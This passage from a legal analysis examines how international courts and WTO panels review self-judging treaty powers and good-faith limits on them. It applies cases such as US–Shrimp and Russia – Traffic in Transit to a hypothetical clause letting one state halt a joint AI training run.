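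France kept its right to refuse despite breaching Article 17. Djibouti argued that a refusal without reasons was invalid, but the judges treated the two articles as separate obligations and thought that if one depended on the other, the parties would have said so expressly. Drafters who want a failure to give reasons to have consequences should therefore write that a halt takes effect, or continues beyond a few days, only if the member has explained it.

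Djibouti had asked for the file, if necessary with pages removed. The Court declined to order France to hand it over because France's refusal was lawful, and added that it could not have done so anyway without knowing what the file contained. It also saw no point in ordering France to publish reasons that were already public. The only remedy was the finding that France had broken Article 17, which the Court called appropriate satisfaction.

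### Judge Keith's closer look

Keith (2008), in *Declaration of Judge Keith*, supported the majority's outcome but wanted a stricter check. He agreed that the Court's power to examine France's reasons was very limited, yet he thought that France had broken the convention in the way it reached its decision. In his view, good faith, abuse of rights and misuse of power together require a state to use a power for the purposes for which it was given, and to disregard improper purposes and irrelevant factors. France's lawyers had accepted that abuse of rights and misuse of power might be relevant.

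Keith found two apparent misuses of power in Judge Clément's note. She had written that Djibouti's new inquiry looked like an abuse of process, aimed only at discovering what the French file contained, and had mentioned that a Djiboutian official had refused to answer a witness summons. Neither point concerned French security, her ground for refusing to hand over the file. Keith allowed that she might have included them only as background, so he called the misuse apparent. He did not ask whether she meant any harm, so on his approach, as on Taylor's, a state can misuse a power without bad faith.

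Keith also criticised the note for not assessing the harm that releasing these particular documents would do, although Judge Clément had read them and the ministries had declassified them. Only 25 documents, about 50 pages, were sensitive in a file of 35 volumes, and the defence minister had said that he did not oppose handing over part of the file. France's counsel told the Court that sensitive information was spread throughout the file, but admitted that he had not seen the documents himself. Keith concluded that Judge Clément should have considered sending part of the file or inviting Djibouti to narrow its request. By considering neither, in his view, she had not paid proper regard to the convention's purpose of giving the widest possible help.

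He anticipated the objection that judges should not second-guess a state's view of its own security. He answered that he had examined whether the decision-maker used the power for its proper purpose and had not weighed the security risk at all. A court can review purpose without deciding how dangerous the documents were.

This distinction would help A's partners a good deal. A tribunal of lawyers cannot easily decide whether a half-trained model was about to become dangerous, but it can find out whether A's officials discussed the danger or the project's share price, and whether they considered anything short of stopping the whole run. The distinction also makes a bare memorandum less useful to A, because Keith criticised the French note for saying too little as well as for straying from the point. But his declaration is one judge's view, and the Court did not adopt it in deciding the case.

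Even Keith, who thought France still owed Djibouti a lawful decision on its request, would have given Djibouti no more than the Court did. He would have denied it any positive remedy because time had passed and Djibouti had done nothing after the ambassador's letter to have the refusal reversed or explained. A's partners should therefore demand an explanation as soon as A orders the halt.

### Security exceptions in trade law

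Tribunals have examined GATT Article XXI more thoroughly than any other self-judging clause. The exception covers only action connected with nuclear materials or with arms and military supplies, and action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". States avoided litigating over it for decades. The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first to interpret it (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025).

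After Russia's relations with Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It banned some goods and required others to enter through Belarus with identification seals and registration cards. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization. Russia argued that it had invoked Article XXI, that only Russia could judge its security, and that the panel hearing the case had no jurisdiction to go further. It did not try to show that the restrictions complied with the trade rules.

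The panel had to decide how much of the exception the words "which it considers" govern. It rejected the broadest reading, under which a state decides even whether there is a war or an emergency. The list of situations exists to limit the state's discretion, and it could not do so if the state also decided whether they had arisen. The drafting history supported the panel, since in 1947 an American negotiator had warned against an exception so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security". A panel therefore decides for itself whether an emergency exists and whether the state acted during it. An emergency means armed conflict or something close to it, such as latent conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state, and does not include an ordinary political or economic quarrel.

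A state has much more freedom to decide which of its security interests are essential, but the panel held that it must do so in good faith. It may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest to escape its obligations. It must describe the interest well enough to show that the interest is genuine, and it must give more detail the further the situation is from war. The connection between the measure and the interest must also be at least minimally plausible. A measure fails if it is so remote from the emergency or unrelated to it that the state could not plausibly have adopted it for protection. If the measure passes, the state alone decides whether it was necessary.

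Russia met the panel's test easily, although it had described the emergency mainly by asking a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country and loss of control over the border. The panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory". It could accept so little detail because the conflict was public knowledge and the United Nations General Assembly had recognised it.

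Russia may also have had commercial reasons for the restrictions. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, found obvious economic motives and thought they cast doubt on both the plausibility of the restrictions and Russia's good faith. The panel's test does not easily detect such motives. A restriction on traffic near a disputed border can plausibly protect security even if it also protects local producers, and the panel did not try to work out which aim mattered more.

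A case between Qatar and Saudi Arabia in 2020 showed that a measure can fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in 2017, citing terrorism and extremism. Qatar complained that beIN, a Qatari sports broadcaster, could not hire Saudi lawyers to defend its rights, and that the Saudi authorities would not prosecute beoutQ, a service that pirated its channels. The panel, whose analysis Weiler and colleagues reproduce, divided the 2019 reasoning into four steps, the last of which tested whether each measure was plausibly connected to the stated interest. It accepted the connection for the obstacles to hiring lawyers, because Saudi Arabia wanted to end contact between the two populations. It found no such connection for the refusal to prosecute beoutQ. That refusal did nothing to reduce contact with Qataris and also harmed broadcasters and sports bodies from other countries.

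Only part of this reasoning would carry over to A's clause. The panels exercised their firmest control over the listed situations, but A's clause has no list. Its only condition is danger, which it leaves A to judge. A would seldom fail the plausibility test either, because stopping a run is an obvious way to avert a danger that arises from the run. The demand for detail is more useful to the partners, because a flaw in a model, unlike a war, may be visible only to the state that claims to have found it. By the panel's reasoning, A should have to describe the danger much more fully than Russia described the situation at its border.

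Drafters could also borrow the list. They might allow a halt only after a model has failed a named safety test or a member has filed an incident report, and leave the member to judge whether the test result or report shows an unacceptable danger. A tribunal could then check the test or the report for itself without assessing the danger.

### The American position and the steel tariffs

The United States rejects most of this. In the Russian case, it told the panel that Article XXI gives each state an "inherent right" to judge its own security. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said that the dispute was "non-justiciable", because a panel had no legal criteria for judging a state's view of its essential security. On this view, the panel could only record that Russia had invoked the exception. Weiler and colleagues record that when WTO members adopted the report in April 2019,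 the United States called it seriously flawed and complained that the panel had made Russia's case on its behalf.

That complaint has some merit, because Russia offered little argument and the panel assembled much of the justification from United Nations resolutions and the surrounding events. The broader claim is weaker. It is hard to reconcile with the American negotiator's remarks in 1947, and a list of permitted situations would have little purpose if invoking the exception always succeeded. Few governments have supported the claim in recent cases, although Bahrain did in the Qatari dispute. Even Russia, which had made a similar argument in its own case, welcomed the 2019 report and later endorsed its approach to emergencies.

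In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports were weakening industries its security depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye challenged the tariffs at the WTO, and in December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States in all four cases. They held that an emergency in international relations must be comparable in gravity to war, and that the worldwide excess of steel and aluminium capacity was not. Because the tariffs failed this test, the panels did not need to decide whether the United States had acted in good faith.

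The US government rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs in response. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's appeal body, which no longer functions, so the rulings did not become binding. In June 2025 it raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries. A joint AI project along MacAskill's lines would have the United States as its largest member, so its negotiators might well want a halt clause that no tribunal can review. They could model it on American trade agreements with Peru and South Korea, under which a tribunal must find that the security exception applies whenever a state invokes it. If A's clause contained a similar sentence, good faith would do little to limit its use, because the members would have agreed in advance what the tribunal must decide.

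### An embassy on avenue Foch

The International Court of Justice (2020) went further in *Equatorial Guinea v. France* than it had in the Borrel case. French investigators suspected that Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, had bought property in Paris with stolen public money. On 28 September and 3 October 2011, they seized his luxury cars at and near 42 avenue Foch. On 4 October, Equatorial Guinea told France that the building there belonged to its embassy, which would have put it beyond the reach of the police. France objected a week later and continued to do so.

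The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, does not specify who decides whether a building is part of one. The Court concluded that a host state may object to the other state's choice, and that the building then does not acquire protected status. It added that a state must use any discretionary power a treaty gives it "reasonably and in good faith". The convention does not say that an objection must be timely and must not be arbitrary, but the judges derived both conditions from this rule and from the convention's aim of friendly relations between states. They took a third condition, that an objection must not discriminate, from Article 47.

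The Court then tested France's conduct against all three. France had acted promptly. Its objection was not arbitrary, because the information it had gave it reasonable grounds to think the building was not in diplomatic use, and protected status might have obstructed a criminal investigation. Equatorial Guinea could not show discrimination, because it identified no comparable case in which France had accepted another state's building. The Court also counted in France's favour that Equatorial Guinea still had its old embassy.

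The ruling helps A's partners because the judges read limits into a power whose text has none. A member that learned of a danger on day 20 and waited until day 80 to act might fail the timeliness condition. The partners would also have lost the whole run for 45 days, whereas Equatorial Guinea lost no embassy. They would probably need to present any unequal treatment of two runs as a sign of arbitrariness, because the invented treaty has no equivalent of Article 47.

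Other parts of the judgment would help A. The Court held that France did not have to consult Equatorial Guinea before objecting, because the convention did not require it. The Court also relied on the risk to the criminal investigation, although France's first letter had said only that the building was private and subject to ordinary law. It was enough that reasonable grounds existed and that Equatorial Guinea knew or should have known of them. A could therefore defend a halt by citing a warning sign that its order had not mentioned, provided that its partners had access to the same data. If such grounds existed, a tribunal that followed this reasoning might never examine A's motives.

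The Court held by nine votes to seven that the building had never been part of the embassy, and by twelve to four that France had not broken the convention. Much of the disagreement was about whether a host state has any power to object. The *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* finds no basis for such a power in the convention, which defines embassy premises by their use. The *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* criticizes the majority for ignoring the condition of use and preferring one of consent. The *Separate Opinion of President Yusuf* (2020) also treats effective use as the key criterion and calls it illogical to dismiss it, though Yusuf voted with the majority that France had committed no breach.

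Two other judges thought the building had become part of the embassy on 27 July 2012, when Equatorial Guinea announced that its offices were there. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bhandari* found a breach, while *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde* did not. *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Xue* (2020) objected mainly to the Court's jurisdiction. These objections matter less for a halt, because A's power is written into the treaty and nobody would dispute that it exists.

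### Standards of review from weakest to strictest

Tribunals have applied several standards of review, which differ in how closely the tribunal examines a state's decision. To illustrate, suppose A learns of a fault in one of the project's data centres and stops the run in all of them for 45 days.

| Standard | What the tribunal asks | Source | Result for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | Did A invoke the clause? | The US position on Article XXI | The halt stands |
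| Permitted reason | Are A's recorded reasons of a kind the clause allows? | International Court of Justice, *Djibouti v. France* | The halt stands if A recorded the fault as its reason |
| Minimum plausibility | Could the halt plausibly protect against the danger A describes? | The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* | The halt stands if A describes the fault in enough detail |
| Purpose and relevance | Did A use the power for its purpose and ignore irrelevant matters? | Keith | The halt is in doubt if A never considered stopping only the faulty centre |
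| Reasonable grounds | Did the facts give A reasonable grounds, and did it act in time and without discrimination? | International Court of Justice, *Equatorial Guinea v. France* | The halt stands if A had reason to think the fault might affect the other centres |
| Necessity | Did the danger really require this halt? | *Nicaragua v. United States*, *Oil Platforms* | The halt fails if stopping one centre was enough |

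The order is approximate. A state with a good reason but a bad motive could pass the reasonable-grounds test and still fail Keith's, because his test depends on what the decision-maker actually considered. The Court's 2014 *Whaling* judgment, which tested a Japanese whaling programme against its own stated aims, belongs close to reasonable grounds in the order.

A's clause most resembles Article 2(c) of the convention between France and Djibouti, so a tribunal would probably first ask whether A had recorded a permitted reason. The partners would argue that A must have had reasonable grounds. They could point out that the 2020 judgment is the later of the two, states its rule for discretionary powers under treaties generally, and cites *Djibouti v. France* in support. A would reply that the diplomatic convention does not contain the word "considers", and that requiring reasonable grounds would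 ignore the word the members chose.

A's reply fits the text better, though a tribunal could give the word some effect and still require a plausible, reasonably detailed account of the danger. The members could settle the matter themselves by allowing a halt only if a state "considers, on reasonable grounds," that the run is dangerous. A would still make the first assessment but would have to show a tribunal the facts behind it.

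## The US–Shrimp test for how a right is used

Most of the standards in the last section test a state's reasons for acting, but a state can have a good reason and still use its right unfairly. The leading decision on that problem is *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (*US–Shrimp*), issued on 12 October 1998 by the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels. The Appellate Body accepted that the United States was trying to save endangered sea turtles, but ruled against it because of how it had applied its import ban.

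### The shrimp ban

Shrimp trawlers accidentally catch and kill sea turtles. A turtle excluder device, fitted in the net, lets the turtles escape. Rules issued in 1987 required American trawlers to use these devices or shorten their tows in areas where many turtles died. In 1989 Congress extended the policy abroad through Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that could harm turtles, except from countries that the US government had certified. A country could qualify if its shrimp fishing posed no threat to turtles, or if it ran a protection programme comparable to the American one. Section 609 also required the Secretary of State to start negotiating turtle agreements with other governments "as soon as possible".

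At first the State Department applied the ban only to fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adapt. Environmental groups sued, and in December 1995 the US Court of International Trade held that Section 609 had no such regional limit and ordered the department to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996. The court refused the department's request for more time. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand began a WTO case in October 1996. The trade lawyer Robert Howse (2002) points out in *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case* that they did so on the day the same court ruled that the ban covered all shrimp from uncertified countries, even shrimp caught with excluder devices.

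The GATT forbids import bans, and the United States did not expressly deny that it had imposed one. It relied on Article XX, which lists exceptions for purposes such as public morals, health and conservation. A panel rejected this defence because it thought states would threaten the whole trading system if they made access to their markets depend on other countries' policies. The Appellate Body rejected that reasoning because many measures covered by the exceptions set such conditions, so the panel's rule would have made most of Article XX useless. The Appellate Body then examined the ban for itself.

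### The two steps of Article XX

A state that relies on Article XX must first show that its measure fits one of the listed exceptions. It must then show that the way it applies the measure complies with the chapeau, the article's opening paragraph.

The United States relied on the exception for measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources". According to Howse, the complainants argued that this phrase covered only things like oil and coal, which cannot reproduce. The Appellate Body held that it also covered species threatened with extinction, and found that the ban had a close and real connection with saving turtles. The ban exempted farmed shrimp, shrimp caught by traditional small-scale methods and shrimp species from waters without turtles. American trawlers had to follow similar rules. The United States therefore passed the first step.

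The chapeau forbids a state to apply its measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in which "the same conditions prevail", or to a "disguised restriction on international trade". The Appellate Body rejected the United States' argument that a difference in treatment was justifiable if conservation explained it. It had already considered the aim in the first step, and if the same aim could also satisfy the chapeau, the second step would add nothing.

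The drafting history supports the Appellate Body. In 1946 the United States proposed a list of exceptions with no conditions on their use. The Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg warned that states often misused animal and plant protection rules to shelter their own producers. Britain then proposed an early version of the chapeau "in order to prevent abuse of the exceptions".

### The line of equilibrium

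A state that invokes an exception takes away something the other members bargained for. The Appellate Body reasoned that if a state could do this abusively, its own obligations would become optional and the other members' rights would be worthless. But the exceptions are rights too, and they would be useless if the chapeau's requirements were too strict. Whoever applies the chapeau must therefore find a "line of equilibrium" between one member's right to invoke an exception and the other members' rights under the rest of the treaty, so that neither cancels out the other. Where that line falls depends on the kind of measure and the facts of the case.

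In the same passage, the Appellate Body called the chapeau "but one expression of the principle of good faith" and described abuse of rights as an application of that principle. It adopted Cheng's rule that a state must use a right reasonably where doing so affects a treaty obligation. It also quoted his explanation that a reasonable use serves the purpose of the right, is fair between the parties, and is not designed to gain an unfair advantage. The Appellate Body added that a state that abuses a treaty right breaks its own obligation to the others. For example, the GATT prohibited the shrimp ban and Article XX might have excused it, so the United States was in breach of the prohibition once it lost the excuse. A's partners need a tribunal to apply the same reasoning to A's promise to help complete the run.

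A measure can be abusive because of its detailed rules or because of how officials apply it. Even a measure that is "fair and just on its face" can fail if officials apply it arbitrarily. For example, an order stopping all runs above a certain size would look neutral, but A might enforce it at only one site.

A minister deciding whether to order a halt would learn much more from the faults that the Appellate Body went on to find than from the image of a moving line.

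### What the United States did wrong

The Appellate Body first examined the US demand that every country adopt the same programme. Section 609 required only a comparable programme, but under the State Department's 1996 guidelines, and in practice, officials accepted a foreign programme only if it required excluder devices on essentially American terms. A government may impose a single rule throughout its own territory, but it may not use an embargo to make other countries adopt essentially the same rule without considering whether their conditions are different.

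American officials made no such inquiry. They also turned away shrimp that foreign boats had caught with excluder devices in the waters of uncertified countries. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and said it suggested that the United States cared more about making other governments copy its regulations.

The United States had also negotiated seriously with some exporters but not with others. In 1996 it concluded a sea turtle convention with countries in the Americas, but it did not propose an agreement to any of the four complainants until after the ban applied to them, and even then the two sides seem only to have exchanged documents. Congress had told the State Department to negotiate, and protecting turtles takes cooperation because they migrate through many countries' waters. The convention showed that cooperation was possible, yet the United States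 had gone straight to an import ban, ordinarily a state's "heaviest" trade weapon.

The deadlines were also unequal. The fourteen Caribbean and Atlantic countries had three years to equip their fleets, while everyone else had four months. The United States explained that the devices were undeveloped at first and had since improved. But governments still had to pass rules, enforce them and equip hundreds or thousands of boats, and India alone estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States had also given the first group far more help with the technology. It could not blame its court for the short deadline, because a state is responsible for its judges as well as its ministers. State A would have the same difficulty if it said that its parliament or a court had forced it to order an unequal halt.

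Finally, the certification procedure was unfair, and the Appellate Body called it "singularly informal and casual". Countries seeking certification had no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer the case against them, and officials gave no written reasons. A country whose application failed found out only because its name was missing from a published list, and it could not appeal.

The Appellate Body held that the differences in treatment together amounted to unjustifiable discrimination, and that the rigid requirement and the unfair procedure amounted to arbitrary discrimination. It therefore did not need to decide whether the ban was also a disguised restriction on trade, and nobody had to prove that the United States secretly wanted to protect its own shrimp industry. The Appellate Body ended its report by stressing that states may protect endangered species: "Clearly, they can and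 should." The United States lost because of how it pursued a legitimate aim.

This makes the case attractive to A's partners. They may never find out why A's ministers acted, but they would know whether A had consulted them, given reasons, or stopped work at one site but not another. The test could apply even to the first version of the invented halt, in which A sincerely believes in the danger, if A carried it out unfairly.

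### What was enough in 2001

The United States kept Section 609 and the import ban but changed how it applied them. Under new guidelines in July 1999, a country could qualify without using excluder devices if its programme was "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, and officials had to take full account of differences in fishing conditions. If a country seemed likely to fail, officials would explain why and suggest how it could qualify, and the country could send more information. The United States also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. These led to a memorandum of understanding in July 2000, although governments still had to draft the accompanying conservation plan.

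In its second *US–Shrimp* report (2001), the WTO Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's argument that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not merely negotiate, before it could impose a ban. Such a requirement would give any country that refused to sign "in effect, a veto" over whether the United States could meet its WTO obligations. The United States had to negotiate with the Asian exporters using resources and energy comparable to those it had used in the Americas, but it did not have to reach the same result. Its ban was justified as long as it kept making serious efforts in good faith.

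The panel had thought it reasonable to expect more effort from the United States because of its scientific, diplomatic and financial resources. The Appellate Body disagreed, saying that good faith applies equally to all members. On that view, the largest member of an AI project would not have to use a halt power more carefully than the smallest.

Malaysia also objected that the new guidelines made no specific provision for its fisheries. The Appellate Body replied that a state need not write a rule for every country's circumstances if its officials can take them into account, and that Malaysia had never applied for certification. As Howse explains, the United States had to accept other ways of achieving the same protection for turtles, but it did not have to accept less protection. Similarly, A would not have to tolerate more danger. But it would repeat the American mistake if its partners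 offered to isolate the data centre from outside networks and it refused even to consider the offer, when isolation would reduce the danger as much as a full stop.

#### Howse's answers to the critics

Howse argues, against many readers, that the 1998 report did not create a general duty to negotiate before acting alone. In his view, the United States broke the chapeau by treating the Asian exporters worse than the countries of the western hemisphere, and would not have broken it if it had negotiated with nobody. The 2001 report supports him because it compares the United States' talks with each group. The 1998 report is less clear, because it also treated negotiation as a milder alternative that the United States should have tried first.

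On Howse's reading, if A warned only five of its nine partners before a halt, the other four could complain of unequal treatment. Oddly, if A warned none of them, no partner could make that complaint, and they would need to find a duty to consult elsewhere in the treaty.

According to Howse, Joel Trachtman and Gary Sampson misread the 1998 report. Trachtman thought the Appellate Body had weighed the benefit to the environment against the harm to trade, and Sampson thought the lack of an international agreement had been critical. Both readings conflict with the 2001 report, which let the United States insist on its full level of protection and did not require an agreement.

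The economist Jagdish Bhagwati complained more broadly that the Appellate Body had in effect reversed long-standing case law. He was "astounded" by this and suspected that environmental groups from rich countries had influenced it. Howse replies that this case law consisted of two panel reports about tuna and dolphins, which the GATT's members had never adopted, and that the treaty's text, which the Appellate Body had to follow, did not support the limits those panels had imposed. He adds that when the law is uncertain, a cautious court should choose the reading that restricts a state's sovereignty least. He is persuasive about the text, but A could use his last argument against its partners, who want a tribunal to find limits that the halt clause does not mention.

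### The rational-connection test

In 1998 the Appellate Body said that a measure's aim could not justify discrimination under the chapeau, but did not make clear what could. It changed its approach in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres to combat malaria and dengue, because mosquitoes breed in discarded tyres. But it exempted tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American customs union, and its courts issued injunctions that let in used tyres.

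The Appellate Body ruled that discrimination is arbitrary or unjustifiable if its reasons "bear no rational connection to the objective" of the measure or "would go against that objective". Brazil's reason for the exemption, its membership of Mercosur, had nothing to do with mosquitoes, and the exemption let in the kind of tyres the ban was meant to keep out. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the exemption and the injunctions meant that Brazil had applied its ban as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and as a disguised restriction on trade.

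*AB in Tyres and the Chapeau Jurisprudence* (2007), a blog post, called the ruling the first to make clear that a measure's objective should be considered under the chapeau. The panel had already moved in this direction, and another post, *Brazil–Tyres* (2007), called the panel's approach conceptually sound. It argued that the standards used in *US–Shrimp*, such as whether a measure was "rigid" or "unilateral", had little to do with the policies the exceptions protect.

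This criticism matters even more for a halt. Any state that stops a run alone acts unilaterally, and an emergency stop leaves little room for flexibility, so calling a halt "unilateral" or "inflexible" does not help to identify an abuse. A tribunal would learn more by asking whether A's reason for stopping one run but not another was related to the danger.

The Appellate Body loosened the test in *EC – Seal Products* (2014), calling the relationship between the discrimination and the measure's aim "one of the most important factors, but not the sole test". The European Union had banned seal products because of public concern about cruelty, but it exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts. The EU still lost because it had not explained how the exemption could be reconciled with concern for seals, which can suffer in Inuit hunts too, and because it had helped Inuit hunters in Greenland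 sell to Europe without making a comparable effort for those in Canada.

### Bartels's rereading of the chapeau

Lorand Bartels (2015), in *The Chapeau of the General Exceptions in the WTO GATT and GATS Agreements*, argues that the Appellate Body misunderstood the chapeau from the start. He rejects its distinction between a measure's content and its application because, in his view, a state has to justify a single piece of conduct, which a tribunal cannot divide in this way. In *US–Shrimp* the Appellate Body considered the statute and guidelines in the first step and added officials' practice in the second, but Bartels thinks this only reflected the evidence each question required. In the seal case, where there was little evidence of practice, the Appellate Body judged the ban under the chapeau largely from its design.

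A halt illustrates his point even more clearly, because it may consist of one short order with no statute or administrative practice behind it. It would be hard to say whether the choice of sites was part of the halt itself or of how A applied it. That classification need not matter to A's partners, as long as a tribunal examines the choice.

Bartels would replace the Appellate Body's approach with a more orderly set of tests. He takes "the same conditions" to refer to the risk the measure addresses. A state that banned goods made by prison labour could treat two countries differently if one used prison labour and the other did not. If the risk is the same in both, the state can justify unequal treatment only if it serves a legitimate goal separate from the measure's aim and the state had no less discriminatory way to achieve that goal. The Appellate Body should therefore at least have considered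 Brazil's argument that it had a right to belong to a customs union.

He applies the ban on disguised restrictions only to measures that combine a proper purpose with an improper one. He leaves open whether a minor improper purpose is enough to condemn a measure. A tribunal would have to decide that question in the third version of the halt, where A has seen a real warning sign but also stands to profit.

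Bartels also denies that "arbitrary" discrimination concerns procedure. Officials can follow a poor procedure and still treat everyone equally, and the word originally referred to discrimination without a proper purpose. If he is right, A's partners could not use a chapeau to complain that A gave them no hearing or reasons, unless this led to unequal treatment. The chapeau's text supports him because it mentions discrimination but not procedure. However, the Appellate Body held otherwise in 1998 and cited that part of its report again in 2014, so a tribunal that followed its decisions would still consider procedure.

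### "Same conditions" for two training runs

If the project's treaty contained a chapeau like that of Article XX, it would help the partners most in the fourth version of the invented halt, in which A stops a run in a rival's territory while an identical run continues at home.

On Bartels's reading, the two runs are in the same conditions if they present the same danger. If A feared what the model might become able to do, two runs with the same design, data and computing power would be equally dangerous wherever they took place. If A feared that spies would steal the model's weights, the security of each building would matter, and A could have good grounds for stopping only the poorly guarded site. Because the comparison depends on which danger A names, the partners should ask A to name it as soon as the halt begins, before A has time to look for a danger that only the rival's site presents.

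A might have caused the difference itself, for example by installing its best monitoring tools at home and refusing to share them with its rival. The home run would then be safer on the day of the halt, but only because of A's refusal. The United States had similarly helped some countries but not others protect turtles. Bartels tentatively suggests ignoring differences that the state itself has produced, so the two runs would again count as being in the same conditions. There is little case law on this point, because as of 2015 no WTO tribunal had found that conditions in two countries were different.

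If the danger was the same, A would have to explain why it spared its own run. It might say that it was keeping one copy running under close supervision to study the fault, which is rationally connected with safety. A promise to deliver the finished model to a customer has no such connection, and continuing the home run for that reason would go against the purpose of the halt. The case is harder if the home data centre also runs a hospital network that A cannot shut down safely. That reason is unrelated to the danger in the run and would probably have failed the 2007 test. Bartels would allow it if A had no fairer option, such as moving the hospital's systems elsewhere first. After the seal case, a tribunal could decide either way.

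The first three versions involve only one run, and all the partners lose the same 45 days. A tribunal would have no second run to compare, so a ban on discrimination would do little for the partners unless A had treated them differently in some other way, such as by warning only some of them. In the second version, where A wants a larger share of the profits, the partners would have to argue that the halt was a "disguised restriction". WTO tribunals have said little about what that term means.

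### Prior talks in an emergency

The United States had more than six years to negotiate between the passage of Section 609 and the worldwide ban, but a government that sees a warning sign on day 80 of a training run may have only hours.

The Appellate Body relied partly on the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which states agreed that measures against cross-border environmental problems should rest on international consensus "as far as possible". Howse argues that these words would be pointless if states could never act alone. Bartels adds that the Appellate Body assumed in *US–Shrimp* that talks would have led to a less discriminatory result, but did not assume this in *US–Gambling* (2005), a dispute about online betting. A tribunal would therefore be unlikely to condemn a genuine emergency halt just because A had not consulted its partners first.

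An emergency becomes a weaker excuse the longer the halt lasts. It can explain why A stopped the run before talking to anyone, but not 45 days of silence afterwards. Even if A had no time for a hearing before it acted, it could have given brief written reasons the same day. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the shrimp ban only while the United States continued to seek an agreement. A tribunal that took the same approach would ask whether A had shared its evidence and considered the safeguards its partners proposed.

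### A treaty without a chapeau

Neither the invented treaty nor MacAskill's draft has a chapeau. A's partners would argue that they do not need one, because the Appellate Body called the chapeau one expression of good faith, which implies that good faith also exists apart from it.

They could also cite the much older *North Atlantic Coast Fisheries* arbitration of 1910. Britain had granted Americans the right to fish in its waters in a treaty that did not specify whether Britain could regulate the fishing. The tribunal held that Britain could make rules to protect the fisheries or to maintain public order and morals. But the rules had to be "equitable and fair as between local and American fishermen", and those made for order and morals could not interfere with the fishing unnecessarily. Bartels sees an "uncanny resemblance" to the GATT's exceptions, which impose much the same conditions.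 The tribunal based its conditions on the duty to perform a treaty in good faith. In *Equatorial Guinea v. France*, the court likewise based the ban on arbitrary objections on good faith, but not the ban on discrimination.

A would reply that the Appellate Body was interpreting the particular words of the chapeau. The Appellate Body described its task that way in the same paragraph as its remarks on good faith, and said that general principles offered additional guidance. Its criticism of the certification procedure also drew on another GATT article, which requires fair administration of trade rules. The drafters of the 1940s added the chapeau because they feared that states would abuse a bare list of exceptions, and they would have had less reason to add it if they had thought good faith was enough. Even Bartels, who accepts that the chapeau resembles abuse of rights, calls it "at best an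 open question" whether the doctrine covers arbitrary discrimination against a state when there is no bad faith.

Another WTO treaty shows how a tribunal can develop a similar test without a chapeau. The agreement on technical barriers to trade, which governs product standards, has no general exceptions provision, as *WTO Seal Products Case* notes. It does require equal treatment of imports, but the Appellate Body interprets this duty as allowing a regulation to burden imports more heavily if the extra burden comes entirely from a legitimate distinction that the state applies even-handedly. This test depends on a written duty of equal treatment, which the invented treaty also lacks. According to the WTO's summary of the seal case, the panel erred by applying this test to the chapeau without analysing the chapeau independently. A could cite that error to argue against moving a test from one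 treaty text to another.

A's best argument rests on Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception. Article XXI has no chapeau, and the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* did not require Russia to negotiate first, give Ukraine a hearing or treat it like other countries. A's self-judging halt clause is much closer to Article XXI than to Article XX, so a tribunal would probably not require A to avoid each fault found in *US–Shrimp*. It could still use those faults as evidence of what A believed. The clause applies only if A "considers" a run dangerous, and a tribunal would have good reason to doubt that A holds that belief if it lets an identical run continue at home.

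## International Court of Justice rulings on vetoes and stopped joint projects

The trade cases concern limits on other countries' goods, not projects that several states carry out together. The International Court of Justice has come closer to that three times. In 1948 it advised on whether a state may withhold its vote on a new UN member to gain something unrelated. In 1997 it ruled on Hungary's decision to stop building a dam system with Czechoslovakia, and in 2011 on Greece's refusal to let a neighbour into NATO. None of these rulings rests on abuse of rights. The Court interpreted the relevant treaty each time and, in the dam case, also applied the general rules on when a state's breach is excused. A's partners could therefore use the reasoning without first proving that the doctrine exists, but only to the extent that their own treaty resembles those the Court interpreted.

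### Conditions on a vote for UN membership

In 1947 the Soviet Union wanted the UN to admit five of the Allies' former enemies together, and it vetoed Italy and Finland when the Security Council would not also accept Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Each permanent member could block any application alone, much as A can stop a run.

Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and, "in the judgment of the Organization", are able and willing to carry them out. The International Court of Justice's *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), requested by the General Assembly, concluded by nine votes to six that a member cannot make its consent to admission depend on any other condition, in particular the admission of other states at the same time.

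The majority found five conditions in Article 4 and held that the list was complete. It reasoned that letting members add political conditions would give them almost unlimited discretion, and that the drafters would have used different words if they had wanted that. But the listed conditions were "very wide and very elastic", and a member could consider any factor that it was possible "reasonably and in good faith to connect with" them. The demand to admit states as a package failed this test because it concerned states other than the applicant, and each applicant was entitled to a decision on its own merits.

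A's halt clause has a similar structure, with danger as its only condition. Under the 1948 test, A could stop a run because a data centre's security had lapsed or a partner was withholding test results, since both are reasonably connected with danger. It could not stop the run to get a larger share of the profits. If A told its partners that the run was safe but would stay stopped until they paid, it would be making almost the same kind of demand as the Soviet Union did.

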